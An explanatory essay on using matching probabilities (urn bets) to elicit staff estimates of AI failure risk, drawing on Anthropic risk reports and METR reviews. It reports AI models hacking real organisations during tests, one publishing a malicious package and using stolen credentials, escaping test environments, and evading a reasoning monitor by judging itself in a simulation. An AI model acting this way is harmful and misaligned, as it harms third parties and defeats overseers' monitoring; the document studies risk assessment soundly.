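# Matching Probabilities for Judging the Chance of an AI Safety Failure

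## What a matching probability is

A matching probability measures how likely a person thinks an event is, using a choice between two bets instead of a direct question. One bet pays a prize if the event happens. The other pays the same prize with a known chance, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn. The person running the exercise adjusts the known chance until the participant has no preference between the bets, and that chance is the participant's matching probability for the event. Economists developed the method to study belief and attitudes to uncertainty. A company that builds AI models could use it with its staff, who have to judge whether a new model will fail after release and have too few similar releases to calculate a failure rate.

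Suppose such a company wants an engineer to judge the chance that, within 90 days of release, its model will gain unauthorised access to a third party's computer system while being used through the company's own products. This case is invented, and all its figures are illustrative. The engineer is asked which of two bets she would rather have. One pays $1,000 if the failure happens. The other pays $1,000 if someone draws a red ball at random from an urn of 1,000 balls, 50 of which are red.

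If she takes the bet on the failure, she presumably thinks the failure is more than 5% likely, so the facilitator adds red balls and asks again. At 100 red balls she switches to the urn. At 60 she goes back to the bet on the failure, at 80 she chooses the urn again, and at 70 she has no preference. Her matching probability is therefore 70 in 1,000, or 7%. The facilitator can find it without asking her to state a probability or measuring how cautious she is with money.

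### The basic terms

The failure is the *target event*, the uncertain event whose probability the company wants to know. Drawing a red ball is the *reference event*, whose chance everyone accepts. In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill define the matching probability as the proportion of red balls, in an urn of known composition, at which a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on the target event.

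*Subjective probability* is a person's degree of belief in an event, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Two engineers can read the same test results and put the probability of failure at 0.02 and 0.10 without either making an arithmetic mistake. The classical way to measure a degree of belief is to put a price on a bet. *Probabilism*, an introduction to degrees of belief, gives the example of deciding how much to pay for a bet that returns £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow. It leads up to this example by describing how things are weighed against the standard kilogram. An urn arguably fits that comparison better than a price does, because one chance is then measured against another.

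At best, matching accurately measures what the engineer believes, and her belief can be wrong. It does not guarantee *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains on about one such day in ten. One release will hardly show whether the engineer was right, because 90 days without a failure fit a belief of 7% nearly as well as a belief of 0.7%.

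*Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the chances themselves are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. *On a Generalized Form of Subjective Probability* (Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja, 2018) retells it with two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. Most people choose the urn with the known mix when offered $100 for drawing red, and choose it again when offered $100 for drawing black. No single probability of red in the unknown urn can explain both choices, since it would have to be below one half to explain the first and above one half to explain the second. A new model's chance of failure looks much more like the unknown urn than the known one, so a person who dislikes unknown odds may give a matching probability that differs from her belief.

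A payment scheme is *incentive-compatible* if, under stated assumptions, a person does best by answering truthfully. A bonus for low risk estimates fails this test. Paying out one of the engineer's choices, picked at random, can pass it, because a false answer can only leave her with the bet she likes less. If she believes the failure has a 7% chance but says she prefers an urn with 20 red balls, she may end up with a 2% chance of $1,000 instead of what she believes is a 7% chance.

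### Why indifference reveals belief

The argument for the method takes a few lines of algebra. Write E for the target event, p(E) for the engineer's subjective probability of it, z for the prize and m for the share of red balls in the urn. Let u be her utility function, a scale of how much each outcome is worth to her. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a person values a bet at the average utility of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. So the two bets are worth:

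Bet on the failure: p(E)·u(z) + (1 − p(E))·u(0)

Bet on the urn: m·u(z) + (1 − m)·u(0)

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature, so we can set u(0) = 0 and the last term of each line vanishes. At the point of indifference the two values are equal:

p(E)·u(z) = m·u(z)

The prize is worth having, so u(z) is more than zero and we can divide by it. That leaves m = p(E).

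Because u(z) cancels, the answer doesn't depend on how the engineer feels about money and financial risk. A price for the bet would. Suppose she values prize money by its square root, so each further dollar counts for less than the last. With a belief of 7%, she would swap the $1,000 bet for any certain sum above $4.90, because the square root of 4.90 is 7% of the square root of 1,000. Someone who inferred her belief from that price would put it at about 0.5%. With the urn, the square root of 1,000 appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the answer is 7%.

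The result also holds under some departures from expected utility. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, describes Bob, who values money linearly and believes a coin is fair, yet will pay only 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar on heads because he gives bad outcomes extra weight. Neth models this with a "risk function" r, which Bob applies to each probability before acting on it. Bob's price shows that r(0.5) = 0.1, but a naive observer would conclude that he thinks heads has a 10% chance. Neth points out that equal weights still imply equal probabilities, and he uses this to find events to which a person gives a chance of one half. The same reasoning applies to the urn. Indifference means r(p(E))·u(z) = r(m)·u(z), and since r always rises with probability, m must again equal p(E), so Bob would match the coin to an urn that is half red.

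Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, argues that a person's utility function also drops out in a related kind of bet, in which people stake lottery tickets for a fixed prize, provided they see the random device as objective and independent of the event.

So full expected utility is more than the method needs. It does need the following:

- The engineer has a single probability for the failure, and weighs it just as she would weigh a known chance of the same size. Ambiguity can break this assumption.
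- The prize is worth the same to her whether or not the failure happens. This is doubtful for someone whose job or shares would suffer from the failure.
- She would rather have the prize than nothing, and more red balls always make the urn more attractive to her.
- She accepts the stated chance of drawing red, and trusts the company to honour either bet.

Careful design can ensure the last two with fairly little effort. The first two concern the engineer's attitudes and position, which the choice of urn can't change. Most of the serious doubts about using the method inside an AI company come from these two.

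### What the reference event must satisfy

Other random devices, such as a numbered wheel or a public lottery draw, would work as well as an urn, as long as four conditions hold.

People must agree on the chance of the reference event. Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja start with a set of outcomes in which any two groups of the same size seem equally likely to a person. For example, any 70 of 1,000 labelled balls should seem as likely to contain the winner as any other 70. They want the fixed points of their scale to come from a "well-understood physical experiment", though they concede that the phrase is vague. In practice, that requirement excludes events such as "Another company reports a break-in by its model this quarter", whose chance is as disputed as the one under study. With 10 balls in the urn, the facilitator can offer only chances in tenths, while 1,000 balls allow steps of a tenth of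 a percentage point and a wheel allows any chance.

The reference event must also be independent of the target event. In *About Subjective Probability*, Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023) describe this independence as running in both directions. Learning whether the failure had happened should not change how the engineer ranks one draw against another, and learning something about the draw should not change how she compares the failure with an unrelated draw. A physical urn easily meets both conditions. Random numbers from the company's own servers are a worse choice when the failure is a model gaining unauthorized access to computers, because those servers could be affected.

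Both bets must pay the same prize, or the indifference point will depend on utility as well as belief. Suppose the urn bet paid $500 and the bet on the failure paid $1,000. An engineer who believes the chance of failure is 7% and values money linearly would be indifferent at 140 red balls. An engineer with the same belief and the square-root utility described above would be indifferent at about 99. The facilitator could not tell from these numbers that both engineers held the same belief.

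Both bets must also pay on the same date. A bet on the failure can't be lost until the 90 days are over. If the urn paid out this afternoon, an engineer who valued $1,000 in three months at 95% of $1,000 today would accept fewer red balls, and her matching probability would be 6.65% instead of 7%. The distortion is small here but grows with longer windows. It is easy to avoid by paying both bets on one fixed day after the window closes, even if the failure happens on day three.

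### Where the idea came from

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. According to *The subjective theory*, a history of this school of thought, he read much of it to the Moral Sciences Club at Cambridge, but it appeared in print only in 1931, after his death at 26. Ramsey wanted a psychological way to measure partial belief, and proposed the odds at which a person would bet. As Neth reconstructs the method, one finds a good outcome b, a bad outcome w and something in between, c, such that the person is indifferent between having c for certain and a gamble that gives b if E happens and w if it doesn't. Then

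p(E) = (u(c) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

This requires knowing the person's utilities. Ramsey also had a method that doesn't, but it works only for a probability of one half. If a person is indifferent between getting the better prize if E happens and getting it if E doesn't, their probability for E must be one half. The prizes cancel, as they do in matching.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, arrived at the same view independently. By his own account he had a complete exposition by April 1928, and he was the first to publish, in 1930. He and Ramsey connected betting to the laws of probability through the Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 40 cents for a dollar if the model fails, and 70 cents for a dollar if it doesn't, has paid $1.10 to receive $1 either way. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives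 the general theorem that betting rates are safe from such a loss if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. The theorem assumes that money measures value, and the same assumption made the engineer's $4.90 misleading.

The French mathematician Émile Borel considered whether such beliefs can be measured. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that probability could not be, and Sakai (2021) recounts in *Émile Borel Versus John Maynard Keynes* how harshly Borel criticised him for this view. Abdellaoui and colleagues trace the matching method to a 1939 work by Borel and a later paper by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann.

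Ramsey and de Finetti's betting theorem derived probabilities by taking the value of money as given, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities by taking probabilities as known. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived both from one set of axioms about preferences. If a person's choices satisfy these axioms, one can describe that person as having a single probability for each event and a single utility for each outcome, which is what the derivation of m = p(E) assumes. Savage's framework also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world.

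Savage did all this without an urn of known contents. In 1963, Anscombe and Aumann got a much simpler construction by using known chances again. As Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain it, they distinguished a "roulette lottery", which has known chances, from a "horse lottery", in which the prize depends on an event such as a race, whose chances can't be worked out from past frequencies. They assumed that people follow expected utility for roulette lotteries, including those whose prizes are tickets in a horse lottery. They then added two assumptions to connect the two kinds of uncertainty. The first is that improving what a person gets under one result of the race, while leaving the rest unchanged, never makes the whole bet worse. The second is that the person doesn't care whether the roulette wheel spins before or after the race.

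This let them define a person's probability that a given horse wins as the one number p at which the person is indifferent between two bets. The first pays the best prize if that horse wins, and the second pays the best prize with known chance p. Both pay the worst prize otherwise. The engineer faced the same choice at 70 red balls, with the model's failure in place of the horse's win and an urn in place of the wheel.

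## How AI developers ask their staff about risk now

AI companies already ask their staff to judge risk, without using urns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented case. It plans to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk every three to six months. For the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), it surveyed 16 members of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Their answers were the main support for the company's conclusion that one kind of catastrophic risk was "very low".

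### The survey of 16 staff

The risk was that AI would automate research and development in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Anthropic worried that progress could then speed up enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals could turn new technology against people. It argued that Opus 4.6 was too limited to cause this, since the model couldn't yet do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company.

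Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored at or near the top on most of them. On another, Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence if the model scored 0.6 or lower, and it scored 0.613. Anthropic's argument therefore relied mainly on the staff survey.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher ("L4" in the company's grading) within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through long tasks. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

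Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. They thought it couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. They also estimated how much the model raised productivity, with answers from 30% to 700% and a median of 100%, but Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood of catastrophe from automated research.

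Five of the 16 staff initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four ended up at "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person with the rest because they were "clearly answering something different".

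The 16 respondents were judging a capability, not whether the model would cause harm after release. A model could match an entry-level researcher and do nothing wrong in its first 90 days, while a weaker one could break into a server. The engineer in the invented example is betting on whether a break-in happens. The survey question was also hypothetical: it assumed that somebody would build the improved tools, and unless that happens, there is no way to find out which respondents were right.

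### METR's criticisms

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It published its criticisms in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026).

One of its main objections was that ticking the lowest box could mean any probability from 0% to 50%. An engineer who puts the chance of a failure at 7% would tick that box, and so would colleagues who put it at 0.7% or 45%. Anyone arguing that a catastrophe is very unlikely has to distinguish between these estimates.

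METR also doubted that the respondents were well calibrated. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report in surveys about AI and their own work. It especially doubted respondents' judgements of how much more a model they had hardly used could do with better tools. Anthropic acknowledged that the survey responses were based partly on use of versions before the final one.

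METR rated three further problems as minor:

- **Framing.** The survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Its first line told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The table containing the crucial question had a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.
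- **Follow-up.** Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied higher risk, and METR suspected that they might feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the exchanges, which gave it no reason to think the pressure was strong.
- **Sample size.** Sixteen is a small number. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had agreed from the start, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed with them, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

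The follow-up arguably matters more than METR acknowledged. Some people may misread the question in a way that raises their answer, and others in a way that lowers it. If Anthropic corrects only the high answers, the overall result falls even if nobody feels pressured.

In its original review, METR also called it a significant issue that Anthropic had miscounted the missing fifth answer as a negative one. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant didn't directly answer and the other fifteen chose "<50%" after follow-up. It dropped this point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved scaffolding, since the survey had included that word but the published summary had not.

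For future surveys, METR proposed an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. The first option would separate the engineer at 7% from her colleague at 0.7%, but would still group 0.9% with 0.01%. METR also asked for more respondents, more neutral wording, and a better account of what access each person had to the model and for how long.

Some of METR's criticisms would apply however well Anthropic ran the survey. AI could still speed up research enormously by doing all the experiments and engineering while humans chose the direction, so the danger remains even if full automation is ruled out. Anthropic also assumed without argument that AI research is an early indicator for other fields, though METR thought this was probably right.

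METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model substantially automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report, so its agreement does little to show that the survey was reliable.

### Risk ratings in words

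The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains something closer to a calculation. It concerns misalignment, which means, roughly, a model reasoning in ways that a fully informed and reasonable person would object to. Anthropic distinguished misalignment it already had reason to expect from misalignment it didn't know about. It then divided the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which shows up across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only under narrow conditions. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critical commentary, explains, Anthropic treated the risk from each as a product of three factors:

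risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm given occurrence × share of harm left unmitigated

Anthropic rated the factors in words, sometimes giving one rating to two of them together.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Occurrence "very unlikely"; no headline rating for harm | "Somewhat likely" |
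| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |

Readers can't multiply words, so each has to choose numbers for them. In an illustrative example for the pervasive kind, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that 25% of the harm gets through. Another might choose 5% and 45%. The first reader's product is 0.025% and the second's is 2.25%, which is 90 times as large, before either has considered how bad the harm would be.

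Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. He also rejects the "somewhat likely" in the table. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, then its checks have already failed, and he sees little reason to expect its safeguards to have worked. Numbers alone wouldn't meet this objection, because staff would also have to judge the third factor assuming that the misalignment had occurred and gone unnoticed. That assumption is easy to forget when judging each factor separately.

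Anthropic thought its claims together implied a "very low" risk, but it settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. In a later system card, the document it publishes with a new model, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. By then, according to Mowshowitz, it was known that a test had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, that the models had hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic had noticed only when it reviewed old records. These incidents resemble the failure in the invented example, except that they happened during testing and not through the company's products.

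Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability. Suppose an engineer is sure that the chance of a failure is 0.1%. She then learns something that makes her think there is a 10% chance that her picture of the model is wrong and the true figure is 5%. Her overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times what it was. But a company might also choose a more worrying word as a safety margin, without thinking the failure any more likely. Anthropic said it made its choice "in an abundance of caution", which sounds more like a safety margin, though the word "low" is compatible with either a margin or a higher probability.

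In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

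METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in early November. Anthropic had supplied extensive unpublished data for it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both reviews endorse the word "low", but two organisations can agree on that word when one means 1% and the other means 0.01%.

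Anthropic has used these words inconsistently. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than before, which could mean an increase of a tenth or a factor of ten. The February report calls the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" in another. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected an editing slip in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, where the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" but the body gave "very low". In August the same one-word difference reflected a considered change of view.

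More than one company has this problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered misalignment risk from AI agents working inside the companies. An exercise like that would be a good opportunity to ask staff at all four companies the same well-defined question.

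### What matching could and couldn't fix

Matching would separate answers that the February survey's coarse options group together. Respondents with estimates of 2% and 40% both belong in the "<50%" box, but they would stop at very different numbers of red balls. METR's suggestion of letting respondents give any percentage would also separate them, with much less effort, so the coarse options alone don't justify using urns. The case for matching depends on its other advantages, chiefly that the number has a concrete meaning and that the company can reward honest answers.

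Matching probabilities wouldn't have helped the people who were forecasting a different threshold. If two engineers imagine different events when they read the same question, their matching probabilities describe different beliefs, however carefully the facilitator counts the balls. Anthropic's August factors are a useful guide to what a company might ask about, but its definition of misalignment covers reasoning that nobody can observe, so nobody could settle a bet on it. A break-in at a third party's system is a better event to bet on.

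Payment only partly solves the problem of framing. A person who privately believes 7% but shades her answer to please the survey's organisers would lose by doing so if the company paid out on one of her choices. But payment doesn't help if the wording has changed what she believes. An engineer who reads that nobody expects to see a capability may sincerely come to think it less likely, and she will then choose the urn at a lower probability. The remedy is neutral wording, as METR recommended. Pressure from colleagues and a financial stake in the release could also, in theory, distort her choices by changing what the prize is worth to her.

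Selective follow-up would damage matching probabilities just as much. A facilitator who questions an engineer who answered 7% but not her colleague who answered 0.7% will push the results down. The company would need to follow up with everyone, using the same script, or with no one. It would also need to keep a record of the first answers and report missing answers as missing.

Matching also cannot make up for a respondent's lack of knowledge. Someone who has used a model for an hour can give the same answer, such as 70 red balls, as someone who has spent a month trying to make it misbehave. So the company would still have to record how long each person had worked with the model and which version they had used.

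## Defining the failure so that a bet on it can be settled

An engineer can't sensibly bet on a failure until she knows what would count as one. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, check whether a question is defined clearly enough by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future. The question passes this *clarity test* if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification.

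Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, apply the test to "price of wheat in 1980". The clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether the price was for buying or selling. They suggest instead the closing price of 10,000 bushels of wheat on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. This version still omits the kind of wheat, which shows how easy it is to miss a detail even when looking for it.

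Ronald Howard, who helped found the field, wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about". He later taught that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge of everything measurable but no judgement. This makes the test hard to pass in AI safety, where questions often contain words that require judgement, such as "serious" and "misaligned".

### Rewriting "the model behaves unsafely"

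The clairvoyant couldn't say whether "the model behaves unsafely" will come true, partly because she doesn't know which model counts. A company may update a model without changing its name, and the same model may run in the company's own products, in its customers' software and in internal tests. The company in the invented example counts version 1.0 and any update released under the same name, but only when people use it through the company's chat application or coding tool. It leaves out customers' software because it may have no record of what the model does there.

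She would then ask what "unsafely" means, and replacing it with "in a misaligned way" wouldn't help. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the three break-ins by Claude models during testing as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, and treats both as misalignment. A bet on "misaligned behaviour" could therefore have paid one side in July and the other in September for the same conduct.

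Describing what the model does is safer. In the example, the failure counts only if the model gets past a login, permission or other access control on a computer system without the owner's consent. The company also has to decide whether to count break-ins that a user asked for, which the example leaves out. These are a real danger, but how often they happen depends on how many criminals use the product, and an engineer who includes them may give a much higher probability than a colleague who doesn't.

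Anthropic's incidents are useful for testing this wording. In one exercise, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. If the definition excluded any target that the user had named, someone could argue that this break-in didn't count. The definition should therefore say that sharing a name with the user's intended target isn't enough to exclude a real company.

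The company also has to set a minimum severity. One of Anthropic's research models scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one of them. The example definition doesn't count scanning, but it does count running a command or reading, changing or deleting private data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Using the stolen credentials clearly meets the definition, but lawyers could argue about the 15 systems because their owners had set them up to install such packages.

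That leaves the dates, the evidence and the judge. The people who released the model shouldn't decide whether it failed, so the company appoints an outside panel and gives it access to the logs. With every blank filled in, the illustrative definition reads:

> The failure occurs if, from the start of 1 March 2027 to the end of 29 May 2027 (UTC), version 1.0 of the model, or an update released under the same name, gets past an access control on a computer system while a customer is using the model through the company's chat application or coding tool. The system must belong to neither the company nor the customer, and its owner must not have agreed to the access. The model must also read, change or delete private data there, or run a command. The failure does not count if the customer's instructions identified that system as a target, and a shared name is not enough to identify it. By 30 November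 2027, three outside experts decide by majority whether the failure more likely than not happened, using the company's logs, reports from affected organisations and published investigations. If they have found no good evidence of a failure by then, the bet on the failure loses. Both bets pay on 15 December 2027.

The company should also decide in advance what happens to the bets if it withdraws the model early. If it cancelled them after any early withdrawal without a failure, it would remove only cases in which the bet on the failure would have lost. That would make the bet more attractive and raise the matching probability. In the example, the bets stand even if the company withdraws the model early.

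### A failure can happen without anyone finding it

The definition separates the failure from the ruling because months can pass between them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day, Anthropic had traced the three incidents to six test runs, the earliest from April, out of 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

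Suppose two employees had bet in January on whether a Claude model would break into a real organisation's systems during testing in the first half of the year. If they had settled the bet on 30 June, the one who bet on "no incident" would have won, even though an incident had occurred.

Even the July review missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A bet on "no incident in the first quarter" would therefore have paid the wrong side even if the judge had waited until the end of July. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

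How soon a failure is discovered depends heavily on how closely anyone is watching. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. In August METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had given it "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties. That would be enough to settle a bet on whether METR would find such a case by the end of August, but not a bet on whether one had occurred.

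Models broke in during six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate is not a base rate for a released model. The exercises instructed the models to attack something, a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Anthropic later tested some of those safeguards on the three incidents from the July report. The classifiers in one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and those in an automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two.

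The invented company can therefore ask about two different events. One is that the failure happens by 29 May, and the other is that the panel finds by 30 November that it happened. If we ignore the chance that the panel finds a failure that never happened, the two are related as follows:

P(found) = P(happens) × P(found, if it happens)

An engineer who gives the failure a 7% chance, and thinks the panel would find 60% of such failures, should give a 0.07 × 0.6 = 4.2% chance that the failure happens and the panel finds it. She would be indifferent between betting on that event and betting on drawing a red ball when 42 of 1,000 balls are red. For a bet on the failure itself, the number would be 70. If the facilitator offers "a bet on the failure" without saying which event settles it, he won't know which probability he has measured.

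Only a bet on the second event can always be settled. But the first event is usually the one that matters for the release, since a failure harms its victims whether or not the developer notices. The company could set a later deadline, which brings the two probabilities closer together but delays payment. It could also find the matching probability for the second event and divide it by the chance that the panel discovers a failure if one occurs. That chance needs to be estimated carefully, because a matching probability of 4.2% implies a 7% chance of failure if the panel finds 60% of failures, but 14% if it finds 30%.

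A bet on the chance of discovery doesn't solve this, because nobody can count the failures that stay hidden. The company could instead plant records of simulated break-ins among the logs and see how many a search finds. The result may still overstate how well the search works if real break-ins are harder to spot. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

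### How much use the probability covers

"How likely is the model to break in?" also fails the clarity test because it doesn't specify a number of tasks or a period of time. An engineer who has been testing individual tasks may estimate the chance per task, while the company wants the chance over 90 days.

The two can differ enormously. Suppose the model fails once in 10 million uses on average, and customers use it 1 million times in the 90 days. The chance of getting through a single use without a failure is 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the uses are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself a million times, so the chance of at least one failure is

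1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

With 10 million uses it would be about 63%. Testers who tried the same model 1,000 times would have a 0.01% chance of seeing the failure.

Uses also differ in how risky they are. Asking for a recipe is unlikely to lead to a break-in, but asking an agent to fix a customer's network might. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. If the n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

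1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

They point out that even small probabilities add up when a company goes from testing a model on thousands of queries to serving billions. The company must still define what counts as one use. Each run in which Claude broke into a real system involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so such a run and a question about spelling are hardly comparable units.

Both formulas take the failure rates as known. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards stop every break-in, and a 50% chance that the model fails an average of twice in 10 million uses. Her average rate is still one in 10 million. Over 1 million uses, her uncertainty hardly matters, since her chance of at least one failure is 9.1%, compared with 9.5% if the formula is applied to the average rate. Over 100 million uses, the same formula gives nearly 100%, but her answer should be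 about 50%, because she still thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards stop every break-in. It is therefore better to match the 90-day event directly than to ask her for a rate per use and convert it.

She also has to guess how many people will use the model, which the sales team may know more about. The company can give everyone the same forecast of use. If use is very uncertain, it can ask one question that assumes few users and another that assumes many, then cancel the bet whose assumption turns out to be wrong. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend the same approach for a sales forecast that depends on whether a competitor launches a similar product, because people find it hard to combine several uncertain quantities in their heads.

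### Catastrophes that would prevent payment

Some failures would leave nobody able to pay or collect. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. If the facilitator offers her $1,000 in that event, she should prefer to bet on drawing red from an urn with one red ball in 1,000, because she could collect only on the urn bet. Her matching probability would be close to zero whatever she believed. A financial collapse that made the prize worthless would have a similar effect.

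One way round this is to bet on a *precursor*, a lesser event that might come before the catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasters can soon check their answers to short-run questions, but the link between those questions and catastrophe is debatable. They propose clusters of early warning signs, each strongly correlated with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the others. They also suggest rewarding skilled forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled team, which gives a result within days. But they recommend treating such measures with caution. A team can also predict another team's median forecast perfectly when both teams are wrong about the risk.

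Matching a precursor gives only part of the probability of a catastrophe. Write R for the precursor and C for the catastrophe:

P(C) = P(R) × P(C, if R) + P(not R) × P(C, if not R)

Suppose two engineers both match the break-in at 7%, and both put the chance of a later catastrophe at 0.05% if there is no break-in. If there is one, the first engineer puts the chance at 0.5% and the second at 5%. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are then about 0.08% and 0.40%, so the second is almost five times the first. The bet measures only P(R), but the engineers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is after a break-in, which no bet can settle.

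Precursors have given forecasters fairly little information. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. They came up with 75 and assessed how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on two groups whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. One of the best questions that would have an answer by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

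The chance of a precursor can also be a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. A small break-in might frighten a company into improving its security, which would make a catastrophe less likely. A model capable of causing a catastrophe might avoid small break-ins because they would expose it. So the company should report a matching probability for a break-in only as the chance of a break-in, and say openly that what it implies about catastrophe is a separate judgement that remains unsettled.

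### One broad question or several narrow ones

The break-in could be split into three smaller events that all have to happen: the model attempts it, the safeguards let the attempt through, and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic made a similar split in August 2026, when it divided risk into occurrence, harm and mitigation.

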